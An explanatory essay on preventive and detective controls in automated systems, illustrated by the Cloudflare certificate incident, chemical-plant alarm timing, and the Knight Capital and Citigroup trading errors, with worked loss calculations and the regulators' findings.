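# Preventive and Detective Controls in Automated Decision Systems: Why Logs Record Harm but Do Not by Themselves Govern It

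## What preventive and detective controls are, and what a log can do

An automated decision system is software that makes or carries out decisions with little or no human action on each one. Brokers use such systems to place trades, welfare agencies to calculate debts, and hospitals to check prescriptions. A newer kind is the AI agent, an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. These systems sometimes do the wrong thing. A preventive control stops an unwanted action or result before it happens, while a detective control discovers one afterward, in time for someone to correct it.

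Most automated systems also keep a log, a record of what the system did. Logs are inexpensive to keep, and investigators can hardly work without them. But a log has no effect until someone or something acts on it, so its value as protection depends on what happens after the system writes an entry.

A bank account has examples of each kind of control. The card machine that rejects a wrong PIN is a preventive control. Reading the monthly statement, and disputing a strange charge while the bank will still reverse it, is a detective control. The refund and the replacement card are corrective action, which is anything people do after detection to stop the process, repair the damage or fix the cause. The bank's list of past transactions is a log. A text from the bank to check whether the customer just spent $900 in another city is an alert, which is a message sent to get a person to look at an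 event now.

Preventive controls also differ in whether the user can override them. The daily limit at a cash machine is a hard block because the customer at the machine cannot override it. A soft block stops an action until the user chooses to continue. For example, some banking apps show a warning with a button to pay anyway when the name the customer typed differs from the name on the account.

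### The auditors' definitions

US federal agencies take their definitions of preventive and detective controls from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's current standards, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, took effect with fiscal year 2026. Paragraph 10.10 distinguishes the two kinds of control mainly by timing. A preventive control aims to avoid an unintended event or result. A detective control aims to "discover and timely correct" one that has already occurred, and GAO adds that its effectiveness depends on how promptly the correction comes. The correction may address the event itself, for instance by recovering a payment, or the weakness in the process that allowed it.

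Because that definition includes the word "correct", a log that nobody acts on does not qualify as a detective control, however complete it is. GAO's example of a control that uses logs fits this reading. In it, a manager responds to incidents flagged in a log report, and GAO classes this as a partly automated control that a person performs. In computer security, *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* similarly defines auditing as recording who did what and later examining the records, and lists recovery from the damage as a separate job.

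GAO's Green Book lists the prompt recording of transactions, and documentation that is ready for examination, among its common control activities. These are controls over the quality of records, and accurately recording a wrong payment does not correct it. GAO also mentions that detection can reduce fraud through deterrence, when people hold back because they expect to be caught and punished.

Paragraphs 10.11 to 10.13 explain how managers choose between the two kinds. Managers weigh how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. They consider preventive controls first, because these generally use resources most cost-efficiently and work well against fraud and improper payments. They consider detective controls second, and a high risk may call for both. According to GAO, managers will rarely prefer a preventive control that they cannot put in place. When this happens, they are supposed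 to strengthen and speed up detection. GAO highlighted the emphasis on prevention as one of the changes when it published the 2025 revision.

GAO gives no figures to support its claim about cost. The claim fits GAO's subject, which is largely public money that agencies struggle to recover once they have paid it out. Detective controls can be more cost-effective than preventive ones where mistakes are cheap to undo and stoppages are expensive.

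### From record to remedy

Six steps lie between an event in an automated system and a repaired harm. Each can fail separately.

1. Record: the system writes the event down. The entry may be missing or wrong, or may lack the one detail that would give the problem away. Without this step the rest cannot start, which is why OWASP's *Security Logging and Monitoring Failures* (2021), from a group that publishes guidance on web security, treats unlogged events as a security flaw in themselves.
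2. Notice: a person or a program sees the entry. Often nobody is looking, or the alert goes to a mailbox that nobody reads.
3. Interpret: whoever sees the entry recognises it as trouble. A faulty payment can look exactly like a good one.
4. Decide: someone with the authority to act chooses what to do. People wait for confirmation, or assume that the matter belongs to another team, or hesitate to shut down a system that may be healthy.
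5. Stop: the decision takes effect in the machine. There may be no off switch, or the switch may reach only one of several running copies.
6. Repair: someone undoes the damage, if it is the kind of damage that anyone can undo.

The links' chances of success multiply. If each link worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 53 times in 100. The delays at each link also add up.

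Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's supporting services, had trouble at several of these links in 2025. The case concerns certificates, the files a server uses to prove its identity to a visitor's device. Certification authorities issue these files. After hackers broke into one authority in 2011 and issued hundreds of false certificates, the industry built Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look up which certificates exist. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the logs exist to detect wrongly issued certificates and do not directly prevent them from being issued.

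Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Fina attributed them to an error during internal testing. The certificates did appear in the public logs, so the logging worked. Cloudflare runs a service that monitors these logs for its customers, but its own system failed to raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. The system also couldn't filter well enough to pick out a bad certificate from the company's many legitimate ones, and because of the resulting noise Cloudflare had not turned on alerts for all its own domains.

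Outsiders noticed the certificates first, and someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two reports then reached Cloudflare through its official channel for security problems, but staff misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list on the morning of 3 September finally alerted Cloudflare, which declared an incident 69 minutes later. Microsoft was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them early the next day, less than 20 hours after the message. Fina had revoked most of the twelve certificates earlier, but three were still valid, and the oldest of these was more than three months old. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, so the delay seems to have done little harm this time.

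Cloudflare later improved only the third link and left the logs unchanged. Yang and Nakarikanti, in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, report that the company's service, by then active on more than 650,000 customer domains, had been emailing customers about every new certificate, including routine renewals that Cloudflare itself had ordered. One customer turned the service off and admitted they had stopped reading the messages. The service now compares the cryptographic key in each logged certificate with a list of keys that Cloudflare generated, and sends an alert only when it finds no match.

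Programmers can also build a log into a preventive control. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that it was entered in at least two public logs. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not check for this proof, which is why Cloudflare called the discovery of Fina's certificates lucky.

### When an alarm counts as protection

Engineers at chemical plants have long had to quantify a chain like this one. They list the protection layers between a fault and an accident, such as a relief valve, an automatic shutdown or an alarm that an operator responds to, and assign each layer a probability of failure. They include an alarm only if the operator can do something useful before it is too late.

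The first quantity they need is the available time: the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and harm that can no longer be avoided. Engineers call it the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it by dividing the distance to danger by the speed of approach:

available time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

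Suppose a compressor's alarm sounds at 80°C and the machine is safe up to 120°C. If the temperature rises by 4°C a minute, the operator has ten minutes to respond. Akintoye and Harrow took those two temperatures from a real design for a para-xylene plant and ran a simulation to find how fast the temperature would rise. They did the same for high pressure and for low liquid level in one of the plant's columns. An industry guide recommends giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. All three hazards developed in far less time than that, so none of the alarms could count as a protection layer.

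The second quantity is the response time, which is the time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop it.

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < available time

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, apply this test step by step. They allow five minutes for deciding if the signal is clear and the process simple, and ten if the operator has to work out the cause. The ten-minute figure comes from estimates for nuclear control rooms, which gave a worker a 90% chance of the right diagnosis after 10 minutes and 99% after 40. They also want the whole response to take at most half the available time, to leave a margin. They give no credit for responding to a new kind of fault, because nobody can say how long the diagnosis will take. This rule is severe for automated decision systems,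 because their worst failures are often new to the people watching them.

Engineers disagree about the minimum time operators need to respond to an alarm. Bridges and colleagues accept a little over five minutes if the response is made from the control room, or ten if it is made out in the plant. Both are well short of the 20 to 30 minutes in the guide that Akintoye and Harrow follow. Barnard and Creel (2015), in *Impacts of Process Safety Time on Layer of Protection Analysis*, complain that people often delay or skip estimating the process safety time.

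Even an alarm that passes the test gets little credit for reducing risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangerous plants, assumes in *Control systems* that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over training, instructions and alarm design, the figure may improve to one in a hundred. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* therefore credits an ordinary safety alarm with cutting risk by a factor of up to ten, and holds any company that claims more to the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems. Bridges and colleagues set the same limit, but according to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, some practitioners give alarms no credit and others credit them with a factor of more than ten.

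Some evidence suggests that trained operators do better than the assumed figure. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at plants in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. Operators responded to critical alarms in 2 to 7 minutes on average, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and never failed. However, supervisors started each drill by handing the operator a card that named the alarm, so the drills measured deciding and acting but not the chance that an operator misses the alarm.

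Missed alarms are a large part of the problem in practice, because a serious disturbance can set off more alarms at once than anyone can follow. HSE advises plants to raise an alarm only for events that deserve an operator's attention. It suggests logging other events, and adds that someone may need to review the log so that maintenance staff step in on time.

Automatic shutdowns fail too. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a faulty sensor kept a high-level alarm from sounding as a tank filled. The independent switch that should have cut off the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded, as Akintoye and Harrow recount. An operator's one real advantage over a switch is the ability to recognise a false alarm and keep a healthy plant running.

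### What a slow response costs

An exploding tank is an all-or-nothing harm. The operator is either in time or too late. Faulty payments, trades and decisions usually do their damage bit by bit, and for those a rough estimate is more useful than a deadline:

lasting harm = rate of harm × response time − what is recovered

A hypothetical payment system normally sends less than one payment a second, averaging $40. After a bad software update, it starts sending 50 faulty payments a second of the same average size, or $2,000 every second. The staff need 2 minutes to notice, 10 to decide what to do and 1 to stop the system. In those 13 minutes, the system sends out $1.56 million in faulty payments. If the company recovers 60%, it loses $624,000.

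The company could add a hard block that stops all payments once $100,000 has gone out within ten minutes. Normal traffic is less than $24,000 in that time, so the limit leaves room for busy periods. During the fault, the block would stop payments after about 50 seconds. The table compares it with two other changes the company could make.

| Arrangement | Time until payments stop | Money sent | Lost after 60% recovery |
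|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only, 10 minutes to decide | 13 minutes | $1,560,000 | $624,000 |
| Staff only, 2 minutes to decide | 5 minutes | $600,000 | $240,000 |
| Hard block at $100,000 | 50 seconds | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Hard block at $30,000 | 15 seconds | $30,000 | $12,000 |

Staff spend most of the 13 minutes deciding what to do. A better alert that helped them notice the problem in one minute instead of two would save $48,000. Letting the clerk on duty stop the system without asking a manager might save eight minutes and $384,000. Even with the faster response, the company would lose six times as much as it would with the $100,000 block.

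To work as described, the block must not lift automatically when the next ten-minute period starts. Otherwise, another $100,000 could leave before the staff finished their work at minute 13. HSE similarly advises that a protective trip in a chemical plant should not reset itself unless someone has justified the automatic reset.

The table leaves out the cost of false blocks, the legitimate actions that a preventive control wrongly stops. A company that pays all its suppliers on the last day of the month may well send $100,000 in ten minutes for good reasons. The block is worth having if

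faults per year × harm avoided per fault > false blocks per year × cost of each false block

The $100,000 block avoids $584,000 of loss per fault. If such a fault occurs once in five years, the block saves an average of $116,800 a year. If each false block costs $5,000 in late payments and staff time, the company can accept 23 false blocks a year before the control costs more than it saves. If the fault occurs once in fifty years, the company can accept only two a year. A tighter limit can be a mistake for the same reason. Lowering the limit to $30,000 saves only another $28,000 per fault, and false blocks could become weekly because $30,000 is close to ordinary traffic.

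The numbers depend on harm accruing at a steady rate and on the recovered share staying at 60% however long the staff take. In practice, the recovered share probably falls with delay, as recipients spend or move the money. If so, a slow response costs more than estimated.

Reversibility, the extent to which someone can undo the harm afterwards, can matter more than speed. If the company's bank held every payment until the evening, the staff would have hours of available time. The 13 minutes they take would then cause almost no loss, so detection would be good enough. If every payment were final immediately, the company would lose the whole $1.56 million. With an injury or a leaked medical record, little of the harm can be undone, so the case for a preventive control is stronger. A designer can also create available time by delaying the effect of an action. An action gate, which is software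 between an AI agent and its tools, can do this by holding an action for review.

### When a record might replace prevention

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used the name "compromise recording" for the idea that a good enough record could stand in for prevention. Two of the paper's eight design principles describe a strict preventive control. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, and fail-safe defaults require it to refuse access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder defended fail-safe defaults on the grounds that they make mistakes easier to detect. A mistake in a system that refuses by default tends to lock out a legitimate user, so people find out quickly, whereas a mistake in a system that permits by default tends to let in someone who should have been refused, and may go unnoticed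 in normal use.

Saltzer and Schroeder took two further principles from physical security, though they thought these fitted computers only imperfectly. One is compromise recording, the idea that a mechanism that reliably records a loss of information might replace a more elaborate one that prevents the loss. Their first example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will see the damage. Their other example was a tactical plan. If the commanders know that the enemy has a copy, they may be able to draw up a different plan, which makes the stolen one worthless.

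The plan is the better example because it includes a remedy. The commanders learn of the theft before the battle, in time to respond. The owner of a broken cabinet learns only that the papers are out. That is enough if they contained a plan the owner can replace, but it doesn't help if they contained someone's medical history. So for a record to help, it has to be reliable, somebody has to read it in time, and the loss has to be one that people can cancel or repair.

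Saltzer and Schroeder saw a use for the idea in computers that record when each file was last opened. If nobody could tamper with that record and the system reported it to the file's owner, it might help expose unauthorised use. But they observed that designers rarely relied on such records, because it was hard to guarantee discovery once someone had broken in. An intruder usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever one can erase the other traces, including the stored records of the tampering.

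Certificate Transparency partly answers that objection. Several independent organisations keep the logs, so an intruder who breaks into one certification authority cannot simply erase the evidence there. The weak point is still getting the evidence noticed. The certificates for 1.1.1.1 were public for months before strangers managed, after several attempts, to alert Cloudflare to them.

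## Two trading errors: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Stock trading leaves very little time to catch a mistake. Software can make thousands of trades a second, a firm usually cannot take a trade back, and prices move against anyone who buys or sells in bulk by mistake. In 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had ordered. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London typed a number into the wrong box and started selling far more than intended. Both firms had limits, monitoring screens and staff whose job included watching for trouble.

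### How Knight's old code came back

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated the failure, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS took each incoming order, called the parent, and sent out smaller child orders until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. It went wrong in five steps:

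1. Knight once used a SMARS feature called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded so far and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. Knight gave up the feature in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. Power Peg could no longer tell when to stop, but nobody retested it.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the same flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that tells the router which code to run.
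4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers. A technician missed one of them. Knight had no written procedure that called for a second person to check, and nobody noticed.
5. On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set to yes. Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares it had already traded.

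Only 212 customer orders reached the defective code, but in about 45 minutes they led to 4 million executions, nearly 19,000 per order, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

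### Ninety-seven emails and a screen

Knight had its best chance to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30. At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending automatic emails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, meant for pre-market trading, had triggered them. A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the opening.

Nobody acted on the messages. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. They were closer to log entries sent by email. The SEC believes that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made the messages part of its monitoring. That seems plausible, since 89 minutes is ample time to compare the software on eight servers. But someone would first have had to ask why a router was generating messages about a feature that Knight had stopped using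 nine years earlier.

Knight had much less time to respond after 9:30. Its main risk monitor, PMON, showed the positions the firm had built up from completed trades. Senior staff saw a large position growing on it at the opening, but PMON raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits for each account, so the person watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy and then gave inaccurate figures. Most importantly, PMON could not stop orders because Knight had not connected it to the system that sent them.

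The growing position was in Knight's 33 Account, a holding account for, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account took in positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

Knight had no procedure for an incident like this and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team tried to find the cause while SMARS kept sending orders. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders with the flag then started it there as well, which made the problem worse.

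Bridges and colleagues give chemical plant operators no credit for responding to a new kind of fault, and Knight's failed repair suggests why. Knight's staff tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the system. They could have disconnected SMARS without knowing anything about Power Peg, though this would have interrupted some legitimate customer orders. A rule that let them stop first and diagnose later would have removed diagnosis, the slowest step, from the response time.

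### The $2 million limit

The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million on its gross position, meaning the total of what it had bought and what it had sold short. Knight had not linked the limit to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. A rough calculation shows how soon the account would have passed it:

average rate = ($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

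time to reach the limit = $2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second ≈ 0.8 seconds

This assumes that the position grew at a constant rate, which it probably did not, because only one server was faulty at first and the attempted repair later made others faulty. But even if the early rate was only a tenth of the average, the account would have passed its limit in about eight seconds, too little time for anyone to read the screen, understand it and stop SMARS.

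An automatic stop at $2 million might also have halted legitimate trading, because the account held several kinds of position for a very large broker. Knight could still have avoided most of the loss with a much higher limit. The table assumes the same constant rate and a loss of about 7 cents per dollar of unwanted position, as in the actual event.

| Automatic stop at | Time to reach it | Estimated loss |
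|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| No automatic stop | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The smaller losses are probably overestimates, because a firm can sell off a small position without moving the price as much. So Knight did not need to set its limit precisely. A limit 250 times higher than its existing one would still have prevented over 90% of the loss if it had been connected to the router.

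The connection would have needed up-to-date information. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but these did not count outstanding orders. A block based on completed trades lets through all orders already on their way to the exchange, and more if the data arrive late, as PMON's did.

Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, according to the SEC. Such a control would have needed no dollar threshold. There is no good reason for a router to buy 10,000 shares for a customer who asked for 500, so a hard block based on that comparison should produce few false blocks.

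One control limited the prices at which SMARS could trade by keeping an order's price within 9.5% of the best market price when the order arrived. It did not stop thousands of repeated trades at ordinary prices, and it did not apply to the 212 orders, because they came in before the opening to join the opening auction.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

Knight was already subject to a rule written for such errors. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system. Their controls must be reasonably designed to stop certain orders before they enter the market:

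- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit on credit or capital, counted across all its trading
- orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range, either singly or over a short period, or because they seem to be duplicates
- orders that break legal requirements that apply before an order is sent, or that involve securities the broker or customer may not trade

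The broker must also restrict its trading systems to authorized people. When the SEC adopted the rule, it required most of these controls to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so that a customer with a fast connection cannot set its own limits. The rule also includes detective controls, since the broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. The broker must review all of these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

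The rule's capital limit applies to orders entering the market, but PMON reported positions only after the trades, so even an attentive person watching it could not have met the requirement. The SEC therefore found that Knight had broken the rule by relying on tools that could not prevent orders beyond a capital threshold. It added that these weaknesses also made Knight slower to recognize how serious the problem was.

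Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied with the rule. In their first assessment, they mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a weaker claim than that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error.

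In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend exercise when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether other systems might also send erroneous orders, as SMARS did ten months later.

The Market Access Rule requires brokers to have preventive controls but lets each broker set its own limits. It had been in force for a year when Knight failed. Such a rule protects the market only if brokers build the controls it requires.

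### How $58 million became $444 billion

Citigroup's London broker, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, did have hard blocks that could stop orders. On 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, one of its traders meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the firm's order-entry system, PTE, directly.

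Two British regulators investigated what followed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly the same account.

PTE let traders enter either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

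The trader then checked the total, but looked at a field that depended on an outside source of prices, which was unavailable. Instead of showing an error, PTE multiplied the number of units by a price of −1 and displayed negative 58 million. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and continued. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56, PTE displayed a warning box containing 711 alerts. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and chose to override them without reading the full list.

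The hard blocks did work. They stopped 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion, and the trader could do nothing to release them. PTE then showed a final confirmation box with the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked OK, and PTE passed the orders to CitiSmart, the firm's automated trading system. The FCA gives figures for each stage:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
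|---|---|---|
| Entered in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed on to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Some accounts, including the FCA's press release, say that controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through. They count as blocked the seven orders that CitiSmart did not accept because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday.

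### Hard blocks that were too narrow

PTE's hard blocks applied to each company's shares separately, rejecting any single order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. London had no hard block on the total value of a basket, which is a group of orders that a trader enters together. Both regulators call such a limit the primary preventive control for this kind of mistake. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The same limit in London would have rejected the whole erroneous basket.

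The $2 billion limit on each order for one company's shares was 34 times the size of the entire sale the trader intended. With 349 companies in the basket, a trader could in principle have sold almost $700 billion without any order reaching the limit. Three days after the error, Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million. A basket of the same 349 companies could still reach $87 billion, so a limit on the total matters as well.

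The FCA identifies another missing block that would have cancelled every order in the basket. PTE had a hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but only for orders that went straight to an exchange or an outside broker. Orders that went through CitiSmart faced only a soft block, at 30%. A limit based on trading volume adjusts to each stock, whereas a single dollar limit may be tight for a huge company and too loose to matter for a small one.

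Calibration was also a problem in CitiSmart. One of its controls suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% to avoid false blocks. This was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the new setting for more than two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more.

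Citigroup restored the 5% threshold on 6 May. On 13 May, less than two weeks after the error, it added both missing hard blocks in London, with the basket limit at $4 billion. The regulators do not report how often New York's block had stopped a legitimate basket, so it is unclear how much false blocks disrupted trading, but New York had traded with a limit of this kind for nine years.

### Soft blocks that were too easy to dismiss

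PTE had a $100 million soft block on the total value of a basket, and the erroneous basket triggered it. The resulting message should have shown the total, but because market data were missing, it showed only that the total could not be found. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader would also have had to scroll to the bottom of the 711 alerts to see this message.

Missing data had therefore undermined two checks, the field that showed negative 58 million and the warning about the total. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults suggests that the system should instead refuse any basket whose value it cannot calculate. This would have caused false blocks whenever the data source failed, but a second source of prices can reduce them.

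Reading 711 alerts at one a second would take almost 12 minutes. Few traders would read them all, particularly if similar warnings usually turned out not to matter. Doctors override medical warnings under similar conditions. When Citigroup investigated a smaller trading error in November 2020, a trader said this pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had already reported in August 2020 that managers in the region did not check whether overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate.

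Better design would probably have helped, but it may not have been enough. The final confirmation box was short and contained the right number, yet the trader approved a sale of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. A soft block relies on the judgment of the person who has just made the mistake, who may see what they expect to see.

### Two teams and a trader

Citigroup also had detective controls running while it was selling the shares. In the first six seconds, CitiSmart generated 284 information alerts, one for each order, because every order was worth more than $25 million. These alerts did not delay any orders.

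The team that normally watched for them was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the warning box appeared. The covering desk, which usually monitored orders from outside clients, did not act on the 284 alerts. As European share prices fell, its staff telephoned the firm's trading desks and checked news services to find out what was moving the market. They did not learn that their own firm was involved until after the trader had cancelled the orders.

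A second team monitored trading for signs of a disorderly market. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts that CitiSmart produced when it suspended orders for exceeding a message-rate limit. The remaining eight gave little idea of the size of the problem. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

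The trader found the error partly by chance, after opening a risk screen at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade properly. The screen should have shown a position of plus $1.075 billion, but it showed minus $800 million, and the negative figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, saw the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering them. Most of that time passed before the trader noticed the problem, and finding the cause and stopping the sale took only about three and a half minutes.

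By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 countries. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Citigroup's error could have done far more damage. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day in line with normal trading volume, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the order was cancelled. The algorithm was designed to get a good average price, but spreading out the sales also left time to stop them. Even so, Citigroup sold an average of about $1.7 million of shares a second, not much slower than Knight's $2.5 million.

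CitiSmart's suspensions also limited the damage by stopping further sales in 242 of the orders until staff released them. Without a response from staff, a suspension kept the order stopped, while any of the 284 information alerts let it continue, so inattention was costly only with the alerts. A firm that doubts whether anyone will be watching should prefer controls that stop the action until somebody responds.

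### When the alarm depends on the block

In a May 2021 error at Citigroup, a software bug switched off more risk checks in the firm's order router than its technology staff intended, including the control against duplicate orders. The firm had asked the staff to switch off some checks because another system already performed them.

Later, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock. An exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff stopped the orders by 14:45, after the router had generated 1,066,493 of them. The firm's own monitoring had not identified the problem. The disabled control was also supposed to send the notification, so the bug had removed both the preventive and the detective control.

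Citigroup had other reasons to distrust its controls before May 2022. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a November 2020 internal audit of the desks in this line of business. The auditors tested 31 controls, of which 8 were preventive and 23 detective. Twenty-eight were manual, and the auditors judged only 61% of all 31 to be effective. In another part of the equities business, traders changed a limit on the size of automated price quotes about 985 times over roughly a year without the required approval. Thirty-one of those changes raised the limit, so it was not really a hard block.

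The regulator had written to firms, including Citigroup, in August 2020 about the importance of automated preventive controls and of hard and soft blocks on large trades. Citigroup replied the following March, acknowledging weaknesses on all 11 issues in the letter and listing 59 actions to fix them. The firm was still making improvements when the trader typed 58 million into the wrong box. The regulator acknowledges that Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its own reviews had found during the period.

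### A disconnected limit and a partial block

Knight's $2 million limit was strict enough, but it was not connected to the router that sent orders, so Knight had to connect its limits to the router. Citigroup's hard blocks were connected and could not be overridden, but they covered only single orders, and the mistake was in the total. A soft block did cover the total, but it was easy to dismiss. Citigroup had to widen the scope of its blocks and set better thresholds.

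Both firms already had the control that would have helped, but elsewhere in the business. Knight automatically shut down some strategies of one trading group when they exceeded limits on profit and loss. Citigroup had the basket limit in New York. Both firms knew how to build such controls, so the harder task seems to have been finding every route by which an order could reach the market and checking that each had a suitable block. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following a trade through all of them. Following an absurdly large test basket through every system might have exposed the gap.

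These cases are weak evidence of how often trading controls fail, because regulators investigate serious failures, while an order that a hard block rejects rarely gets a public report. Successful detective controls are also underreported, since an error that a monitoring team catches in its first minute rarely becomes well known. The two investigations are better evidence of what happens when a preventive control is missing. At Knight, people saw the position growing almost at once but still needed 45 minutes to stop the trading.

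### The rules in Britain and recent changes

British rules also require prevention. The Prudential Regulation Authority's Algorithmic Trading Rule 2.1 requires a firm to have effective systems and risk controls, with appropriate trading thresholds and limits, that prevent it from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. Rule 2.2(2) requires the firm to test and monitor those systems properly. The FCA's Rule 7A.3.2 has similar requirements. As with the American rule, the firm chooses the thresholds, and the regulator may later judge them inadequate.

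Both regulators found that Citigroup had broken these rules and other general duties. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The case was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its Algorithmic Trading Rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator on it.

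The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which created no new requirements, examined ten firms that trade by algorithm and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so that an order breaching a limit could not leave the firm. Knight had no adequate control at that point in the chain. At some firms, though, it was unclear who was responsible for particular controls, which makes it easier for a temporary setting like Citigroup's 15% threshold to become permanent. The sample was small, and the firms were specialist trading companies, whereas Citigroup is a large bank.

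American brokers still have trouble with calibration. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025), the private body that supervises US brokers under the SEC, lists common failures under the Market Access Rule. Some firms set limits that were unreasonable for their business, or could not show why a limit was reasonable. Some excluded certain order types from their price controls, and others had no adequate procedure for restoring a limit after a temporary increase. FINRA does not say how many firms had each problem.

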